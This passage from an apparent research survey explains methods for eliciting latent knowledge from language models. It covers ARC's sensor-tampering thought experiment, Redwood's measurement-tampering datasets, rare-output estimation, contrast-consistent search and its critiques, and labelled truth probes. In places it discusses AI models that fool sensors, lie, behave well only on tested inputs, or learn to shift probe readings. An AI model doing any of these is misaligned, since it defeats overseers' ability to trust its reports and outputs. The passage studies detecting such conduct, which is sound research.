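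ARC's proposed remedy needs a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, and whenever the trapdoor works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there. A thief has to fool each sensor separately, so the detector could test why the sensors agree instead of why each one gives its reading. ARC put this idea aside until it had a definition of "explanation" to try it with.

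### Redwood Research's measurement-tampering benchmark

Without waiting for that definition, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets for studying the problem, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted examples can include "fake positives", where every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad. A detector has to score real positives above fake ones, as measured by AUROC, without seeing the true outcomes of untrusted examples in training.

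The first dataset consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. Three checks record the greatest shine of anything inside, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, all three checks pass although the robber has removed the diamond, because an equally hard rock satisfies the hardness check and the protector's code has rewritten the other two. The training set has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

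| Dataset | Measurements | Model and parameters | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | three checks on a Python object | Codegen, 350 million | 25,000 | four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 3,825 | three probing techniques beat the baselines |
| Text properties | GPT-4's answers to three questions about a rewritten text | MPT, 7 billion | 5,313 | two probing techniques beat the baselines |
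| Function correctness | results of 5 to 10 test cases | Codegen, 2 billion | 113,560 | the baselines beat the new techniques |

The technique that did best on the stories and the rewritten texts uses examples of failed tampering. If the shine check is positive and the hardness check is negative, someone may have tried to fool both and succeeded with only one. Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to predict the measurements. They then trained a linear probe on its activations to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. Finally, they applied the probe to cases where all the measurements were positive. This method does not require labeled examples of successful theft.

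One baseline was easy-to-hard generalization from the trusted examples to the untrusted ones. It did badly on the stories, where probes trained on the trusted examples ranked fake positives above real ones more than half the time.

The researchers also trained a model on the true outcomes to see how well a detector could do at best. On the stories and the rewritten texts, no technique came close to that model's performance. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond programs. According to the main discussion, no technique came close, but according to a summary, four did. Roger and colleagues consider this their least realistic dataset in any case.

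The function dataset is closest to current practice, since developers already reward models for code that passes tests. Simple baselines did best on it, so that result gave developers no reason to adopt the new techniques. The dataset was also a poor test of the techniques, because the model was bad at predicting whether a program would pass all its tests (an AUROC of 0.80), and even training on the true outcomes gave weak results.

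Researchers tested anomaly detection further, including on "quirky" models fine-tuned to give wrong answers in certain contexts. ARC itself went back to work on the missing definition.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC proposes heuristic arguments as a form of explanation. A heuristic argument is an estimate of what a network does, derived from its weights without a proof and revised when someone finds more structure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit common among mathematicians of treating two quantities as unrelated until they see a reason to think otherwise.

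ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three conditions separately takes roughly three million samples, but observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. If the second condition turns out to always hold when the first does, the estimated probability of the catastrophe rises to 10⁻¹². The main open problem in the 2022 paper was to find a general procedure that accepts sound arguments of this kind but not spurious ones.

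For a neural network, the calculation goes layer by layer. For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, z), where z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and the two inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then z has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and we can calculate the neuron's average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, without running it on any inputs. In later layers, the neurons depend on each other and their values no longer follow a normal distribution. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, therefore carries forward the averages, the covariances and some higher-order statistics that measure the departure from normality.

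ARC insists that such an estimator must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that people try. Suppose the estimator first estimates, from the structure of a function that takes n bits, that the function's average output is 0. Somebody then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but ARC wants its estimator to return 100/2ⁿ until it has an explanation for the pattern.

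### Very rare outputs

With a good enough estimator, developers could assign a probability to failures too rare to appear in testing, then train the model to lower that probability. Research that began with getting honest answers from models thus moved to estimating the probability of rare outputs.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the Alignment Research Center's first empirical paper, tested estimation methods on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers were small, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton chose tokens that a model outputs on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true frequencies. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

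Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects the estimate to account for that search. Activation extrapolation starts from ordinary samples. One version splits the last activation of each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an actual bad input, and developers who can find one can already train the model on it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both methods. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no trigger, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation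 tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other.

ARC then turned to theory on simpler networks, as Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Its new target was the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any kind of network, an estimator that reasons from the weights and has a suitable explanation of the network's structure can be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC thinks a second program could build that explanation while the network trains, in about the time that training takes. That would roughly double the compute required, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. In 2021 it had wanted a system with a reporter to need about as much compute as one without.

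Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) have the best results so far, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of fully connected layers, with random weights and at most 256 neurons per layer. One with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights. With the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of cumulant propagation had about 1/1,000 the squared error of sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 1/10 to 1/100 on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed version was less accurate than sampling. They also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in networks with four layers. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, the typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities as low as one in 570,000.

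None of these networks had been trained, and the method's guarantees hold only for random weights. As a demonstration, Wu and colleagues used the method to train a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random one sixteen neurons wide, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In 2025, ARC also reported partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. So far, ARC's sample-free method has worked on untrained networks, but on small trained transformers ARC has beaten plain sampling only with methods that themselves draw samples.

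### The programme and its odds in 2026

A 2026 overview by one researcher at ARC, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan. People would monitor training for structure as it forms, give that structure to an estimator of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is low enough. The last step would be the kind of training method that production lacks. But according to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice. Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan and is "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

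The Alignment Research Center has also started a contest for better estimation algorithms on random MLPs. Entrants can compare their algorithms with sampling on an actual network, whereas entrants in the 2022 contest could only argue with hypothetical counterexamples.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explains why he came back as executive director. He calls ARC's approach the most promising single "backup plan" and puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The plan requires that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, which he considers very likely, and that such explanations are practical to find, which he considers less than 50% likely. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

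People who know the programme well also disagree about the second bet. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, includes a debate over whether any loss function could select good explanations. One argument that a loss function could do this is that ordinary training already determines which facts a network memorizes and which it compresses into a general rule, without anyone specifying how.

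Christiano's public statements that autumn were no more optimistic. In October he told reporters that ARC's chance of success was closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. He said the research could become useful but probably wouldn't fundamentally change people's ability to control AI. He also expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard post-training technique that he helped introduce, to break down at some point. In November he gave three lectures on the risk of an AI takeover and described the available fixes as "promising but partial". Rob Wiblin, who hosted the podcast version, opened it by describing ARC's work as a "theoretical backup plan" in case today's methods fail completely.

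### How far the worst-case standard explains the gap

The worst-case standard explains much of what ARC did. In 2022 its researchers were looking for a theoretical solution that would hold for any network, and their first empirical paper came out almost three years after the original report. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes finding ELK philosophically sensible but having trouble turning it into experiments on current models. ARC wrote in 2022 that existing models posed hard anomaly-detection problems but no hard instances of ELK, so experiments on ELK might have taught its researchers little at the time.

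ARC's worst-case standard explains much less about other groups' work. ARC is small, and Shallow Review's survey entry *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work full time on this line of research. ARC also encouraged others to look for methods that work on realistic networks, even if those methods would eventually fail, and published a list of problems to start with. Redwood judged its techniques by their average scores and did not rule any out because of a hypothetical counterexample. The techniques still fell short of what training on true outcomes could achieve, and they lost to simple baselines on the most realistic data.

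Christiano and his colleagues had no working average-case method to hold back for lack of a guarantee. Their sample-free estimator can't yet supply a training objective for a network that has learned something, and a production method would need one whatever standard it had to meet. They might have found a practical method if they had spent those years looking for one.

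## Contrast-consistent search, a label-free objective for a probe

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a training objective that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and ran it on real language models. They cited the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report, which had posed the problem, but set aside its worst-case standard. They treated the problem as an empirical one on which they could already make progress using current models.

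"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. If some direction in a model's activations tracks truth, the two answers should get opposite readings along it on every question. CCS searches for such a direction without using labels for which answers are right, so in principle it could work on questions that nobody can answer.

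### From a question to a pair of readings

CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that give opposite answers to the same question. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). For film reviews, the two answers are "positive" and "negative". CCS then runs both texts through the model and records the activation at the last token, usually in the last layer.

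One text in each pair is true and the other is false. They also differ in that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which doesn't help identify the true one. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues normalize the "Yes" and "No" texts separately, subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text and doing the same for the "No" texts.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No". The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.

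| Text | Activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before normalization, a probe that used only the first number would give opposite readings within every pair and output "yes" for every question. Normalization sets the first number to 0 in every case, so only the truth signal remains.

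The example works out neatly because "yes" is the right answer to exactly half of the questions. If "yes" were right nine times out of ten, subtracting the average would also remove most of the truth signal, leaving a true "Yes" text with a second number of only 0.2. Burns and colleagues balanced the right answers in their datasets, which required labels.

Finally, CCS fits a linear probe p to the normalized activations. The probe has the same form as the one in the first section, a weighted sum converted into a probability. Fitting changes only the probe's weights and constant. CCS therefore produces a separate set of answers, read from the activations, but doesn't make the language model's own answers any more honest, because the model's weights stay the same.

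### The loss

For each contrast pair, the loss is

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The left-hand term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always returns 0.5 would make this term zero, so the right-hand term penalizes low confidence. It is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
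|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.1, the average is 0.9, so the answer is "yes".

A probe that reads 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" has the same loss as one that reads 0.1 and 0.9, but the two give opposite answers. The loss therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects falsehood, and someone must then decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also described a way to decide without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement.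 The group that contains the joined statement is therefore the false one. They suggested this as possible in principle, and it works only if the model also represents the truth of joined statements. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false model outputs, still uses training labels to decide which end means "true" in its version of CCS.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on ten datasets. The questions covered review sentiment, article topics, whether one sentence implies another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, used 60% to fit the probe and tested it on the rest. For each fit, they started from ten random sets of weights and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

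The main baseline was the model's own answers, with the cut-off adjusted so that they split evenly between the two options. Burns and colleagues left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. These are the accuracies for the other five models, in percent.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
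| Model's own answers | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Probe trained on labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the model's own answers by 4 points on average, and most of that gain came from T5 and GPT-J, which answered badly when asked directly. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, CCS gained less than 2 points. A probe trained on labels did 12.5 points better than CCS on average, so the activations held much more usable information than CCS found.

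Other results were more encouraging. The accuracy of CCS varied about half as much from prompt to prompt as that of the model's own answers. A probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so it hadn't just learned a quirk of product reviews. Burns and colleagues also tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put the answer in the middle of the text, where the model's final output contains little information about it. CCS still classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the outputs.

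The experiment closest to the ELK problem tried to mislead the models. The researchers put a list of absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected the models to imitate the list and answer wrongly, even if the right answer was still in their activations. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%.

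This evidence is weaker than it looks. The list substantially reduced the accuracy of only UnifiedQA, so the other models had little lost accuracy for CCS to recover. A list of correct answers had a similar effect, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the odd text may have confused the model. The result also depended on where they read the activations. When they used the half of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the model's own accuracy. The researchers did not test a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no existing set-up for that.

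### How much the loss adds to the contrast pairs

The table above includes principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't use the CCS loss. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two normalized activations in each pair, and its accuracy was only 1.1 points below that of CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2023 calculation by Emmons that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that much of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and little from the loss.

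A short calculation shows why such different methods agree. Let a and b be the positions of x⁺ and x⁻ along some direction. Normalization makes both averages zero, so the variance that PCA maximizes is

average of (a − b)² = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab.

The squares a² and b² are large when the two positions are far from zero, which resembles confident readings. The term −2ab is large when the positions have opposite signs, which resembles consistent readings. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favours roughly the same properties as the CCS loss does, although nobody designed it around the logic of truth.

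In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama 2, with 30 random starts for each probe. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone, which is based on the logic of truth, gave 60% to 70%.

The confidence term was meant only to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but Schouten and Bloem found that it also pushes the probe towards the most prominent differences in the data. If the weights have a fixed length, a probe can give confident readings only along a direction where the activations are widely spread. In well-made contrast pairs, the most prominent difference is often between true and false statements, but the loss doesn't require this.

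*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged about 75% accuracy. They can beat 50% because the evaluation allows swapping any probe's "true" and "false" answers afterward. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth, but agreed that future work should use random probes as the baseline.

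Roger also measured the loss on questions that the probe hadn't seen in training, which the original paper hadn't reported. This loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is what a probe would get by returning 0.4 for every text. The probes often rated both answers to a new question true, or both false. Their final answers were still usually right because they tended to give the right answer a higher probability. Burns replied that he cared more about accuracy than loss, and that people could include the questions they want answered in the training data, since the method needs no labels. That is a fair defence of CCS as a way to sort questions into two groups. But it's hard to attribute its accuracy to the logical consistency of truth if the probe is often inconsistent on new questions.

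### The arbitrary-feature theorem

Farquhar and colleagues at Google, including the ELK prizewinner Vikrant Varma, proved that a probe can minimize the loss perfectly without detecting knowledge.

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0,

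and the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its "answers" are the parity of the letter count. With the less extreme readings that real probes give, it would have a loss of 0.01, just like a probe for truth that returns 0.9 and 0.1.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both readings with one minus the reading, on any subset of questions, reverses the answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged. This requires a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form favours low readings for no good reason. The corrected term squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For example, readings of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and both pairs have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 600 training questions, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers,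 all with the same loss.

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond from the vault and left the camera showing a false picture. For the question "Is the diamond still there?", a probe that works like a direct translator might assign 0.1 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no", while one that works like a human simulator would assign the reverse. Both have a loss of 0.01. Because people's beliefs are also usually consistent under negation, this test can't separate what the model represents as true from what a person would conclude.

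The theorems do not establish which probe training will find. Farquhar and colleagues say that a linear probe may not be able to express a given rule, and that the result depends on the training procedure's inductive bias. However, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that researchers commonly have fewer data points than an activation has numbers, in which case a linear probe can reproduce almost any labelling of its training data. Like the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples, the theorems show that a bad solution exists but not that training reaches it, so Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training does.

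### Banana, Shed and Alice

They used the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, T5, and a version of T5 that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each experiment, they changed only the prompt and fitted probes from 50 random starts. They also tried PCA and k-means, a standard method for sorting points into groups.

One experiment added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in each pair of film reviews. On Chinchilla, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance level, 50%. PCA and k-means mostly separated the reviews by the added word. CCS results split into two groups, and a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

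To get a low loss, the probe must respond to the combination of the answer and the word "Banana" or "Shed". It has to give a high reading for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and a low reading for the other two combinations. This combination flips between the two answers, as the theorem requires. A detector for "Banana" alone would have a high loss because the word appears in both texts of a pair. Its readings might be 0.9 and 0.9, for example, which give a loss of 1.45. The activations evidently contained the combination in a form that a linear probe could read, and it was more prominent than the sentiment of the review.

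The next experiment replaced this crude feature with something more likely to appear in real data, a stated opinion. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Stating her opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the original T5, while the instruction-tuned T5 needed several repetitions to show a similarly clear effect.

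Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may not have found anything like Alice's beliefs, and could just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text. To avoid this, they gave Alice an implicit opinion in a third experiment. The task was to identify the topic of a passage, and worked examples in the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. The prompt didn't give her answer for the passage in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies while still doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

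This third result is the most worrying for ELK, because a probe that followed Alice would pass every check on topics other than companies. It is also the least general. PCA and k-means still mostly gave the right topic for companies. The CCS probes on the original T5 mainly learned whether the passage was about a company, while those on the instruction-tuned T5 were accurate on all topics, including companies.

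Farquhar and colleagues also tested three reasonable prompts without adding a distracting feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The first prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The second began by telling the model to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, both longer prompts gave better accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. If a method has found what a model knows, an instruction about style shouldn't matter much. Without the right answers, researchers also can't tell which prompt gives the best probe.

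Unlike the original CCS procedure, the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues used the corrected confidence term and one prompt template at a time, though they found that using several templates made little overall difference. They also reported every random start, while Burns and colleagues kept only the one with the lowest loss. Choosing by loss would give a single probe instead of a mixture, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that probe to be the truthful one.

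### Whether models have few truth-like features or many

Burns had anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, including whether a statement is actually true. If so, researchers could list the candidates and would need only a little more information to pick the right one. CCS would then be a first filter, and the theorem would matter less because the model would not represent most arbitrary rules, such as whether a statement has an even number of letters.

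Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as different superstitions, when it predicts text from the internet. All these beliefs would satisfy negation consistency, and probably any further consistency rule researchers might add.

Roger ran CCS repeatedly to find more candidates, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the accuracy of a probe for all the datasets together fell from 92% to 91% after he removed the first direction. He concluded that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 more bits of information, because combinations of these directions are often good candidates too.

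Burns replied that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. An example from the same discussion supports him. If all true statements sit at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate classifies every statement correctly. The coordinates are at right angles to each other, but they all give the same answers. The relevant test is whether the probes disagree on some questions, and Roger's experiment didn't measure that.

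The Alice experiments do show such disagreement, but the prompts were written to make her opinion relevant. They are good evidence that a model can represent a character's view prominently when the text calls for it, but weaker evidence that many such views are active on an ordinary question. Burns's argument could therefore be right about ordinary prompts. It would still leave at least two candidates, what the model represents as true and what a person would say. The 2021 report had tried to separate these two answers, and people lack the information needed to choose between them on questions they can't check.

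Some evidence suggests that label-free probes can pick out the right candidate. Researchers fitted probes to the deliberately error-prone quirky models in contexts where the models answered truthfully. In the middle layers, probes fitted with and without labels both generalized well to the untruthful contexts, and from easy questions to hard ones. The models seemed to keep a representation of the right answer even when their training called for a wrong one. Burns hoped for this behaviour, but the researchers could check the probes because they already knew the right answers.

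### Repairs and later tests

Researchers have tried to repair several parts of the method, including the loss, which Fry, Fallows and colleagues changed in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). According to Farquhar and colleagues, this improved accuracy even though the new probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes it doubtful that they can usefully be treated as probabilities.

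*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalization step instead, sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. For example, the invented activations above could have a third number that is 3 for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and −3 for the other two combinations. This number averages zero over all the "Yes" texts, so ordinary normalization leaves it in place. If the "Banana" texts form their own cluster, the third number is 3 for every "Yes" text in it. Subtracting their average removes the distraction and leaves the truth signal.

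But clustering helps only with a distraction that is unrelated to truth. If Alice is right about 90% of the questions, the cluster where she says "yes" consists mostly of questions whose answer is "yes". Subtracting that cluster's average would also remove most of the truth signal. A human simulator and a direct translator agree on every question that people can answer correctly, so clustering can't remove one and keep the other on those questions.

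Schouten and Bloem removed the dependence on random starts by recasting the search as an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly. They observed that the consistency term is also small along any direction where the activations barely vary, since both readings then stay near 0.5. Their version therefore looks for directions where the sum of the two activations in a pair is small relative to the spread of the activations. The resulting probes are about as accurate as CCS, and the eigenvalues also show how many features flip between the two answers. In the datasets where CCS was unreliable, such as the sentence-inference set RTE (54% accuracy), the pairs didn't isolate a single feature. The method can show researchers that several candidates exist, but they still have to determine which one is truth.

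By 2025, researchers were using CCS mainly as a baseline or a starting point for measurements. EleutherAI's project on eliciting latent knowledge built on the method. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses it to build metrics of how robust a model's latent knowledge is. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with a method that fine-tunes the model on labels the model generated. CCS performed much worse, even using its best layer and better orientation on each dataset.

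| Benchmark | CCS | Label-free fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (comparisons of assistant answers) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Success on these benchmarks doesn't prove that a method will find knowledge people lack, since people wrote the answer keys. But it is a reason not to use CCS even on questions people can check.

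### A loss that did not single out knowledge

From December 2022, CCS gave researchers a loss that took little compute, needed no labels during fitting and worked on real models. The first explanation for the missing production method, that researchers had no loss to optimize, therefore needs revising. A loss for honest reporting has to be lower for honest reports than for other consistent answers, and the CCS loss wasn't. Whether a CCS probe found truth depended on the prompt, the layer, the model and sometimes the random starting weights.

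To use even a reliable CCS probe in production training, developers would have needed to turn its readings into a reward for the model's own answers, and the model might have learned to change the readings rather than improve its answers. The method also works only on questions with two opposite answers, while an assistant mostly writes open-ended text. Burns and colleagues listed extending it beyond yes-or-no questions as future work.

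The worst-case standard explains little about why developers didn't adopt CCS. Burns and colleagues explicitly chose not to use that standard and argued for their method with the average scores they published. The theorem is a worst-case argument of a kind, and it may have put some researchers off. But CCS also did worse on average than a probe trained on labels, and later worse than label-free fine-tuning, so a developer who cared only about average performance had no reason to adopt it. The 2022 results partly fit the low-demand explanation. CCS gained most on T5 and GPT-J, the two models that answered worst when asked directly, and less than 2 points on UnifiedQA, which answered best.

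Farquhar and colleagues expected further consistency rules to have the same problem. In a talk also titled *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, one of them suggested looking for structural differences between how a model represents truth and how it represents other consistent features. The Alignment Research Center had a similar idea in 2021, when it wanted to distinguish honest answers from merely convincing ones by the reasons behind them. Most researchers who kept working with probes went back to training them on labeled data.

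## Truth probes trained on labelled statements

Training a probe on labelled statements avoids two of the problems with contrast-consistent search (CCS). The labels determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", and an irrelevant word such as "Banana" can't lower the loss unless it correlates with the right answer. But people have to supply the labels, so the training set can contain only statements they can check. The probe helps with eliciting latent knowledge only if it is also accurate on statements they can't check.

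### Two ways to find a truth direction

Logistic regression fits the kind of probe that the first section described, adjusting the weights w until the average loss on the labelled statements stops falling. The other common method needs no optimization. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and uses the difference as the weights:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared both methods on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They used short, uncontroversial statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. To choose which activations to probe, they took a prompt ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations around the claim's full stop made the model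 more likely to label it "TRUE", so they fitted their probes there.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions in the same data. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated property, whether the statement concerns Europe, along (0.6, 0.8), each with a strength of +1 or −1. True statements then sit at (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), and false ones at (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along the truth direction. Logistic regression finds (0.8, −0.6), which classifies well because it ignores the Europe property and so leaves the widest gap between the two groups. But (0.8, −0.6) equals 1.25 times the truth direction minus 0.75 times the Europe direction, so adding it to an activation changes both properties.

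A property that correlates with truth in the training data causes more trouble, and neither method can avoid it. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as an example, since Paris and France often appear together. In these invented activations, the first number represents truth and the second represents association. Both probes use the difference of means.

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Reading if trained on the first two rows | Reading if trained on all four |
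|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe has weights (2, 4) and misclassifies both negated statements. Adding the negated statements to the training data cancels the association and leaves weights (2, 0). In the experiments, probes trained on statements and their opposites also did better on other datasets. On the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

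Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes weren't just detecting probable text. For plain statements about cities, the probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement correlated strongly with its truth (0.85), but for negated statements the correlation was −0.63. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some of the datasets where likely statements weren't reliably true.

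### Steering with the direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction θ to an activation h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αθ

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Marks and Tegmark used steering to test whether a model uses the direction a probe found. They prompted Llama 2 to label Spanish translations as true or false and shifted the activations at the end of each statement. In their measure, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for probes trained on statements about cities and their negations.

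| Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
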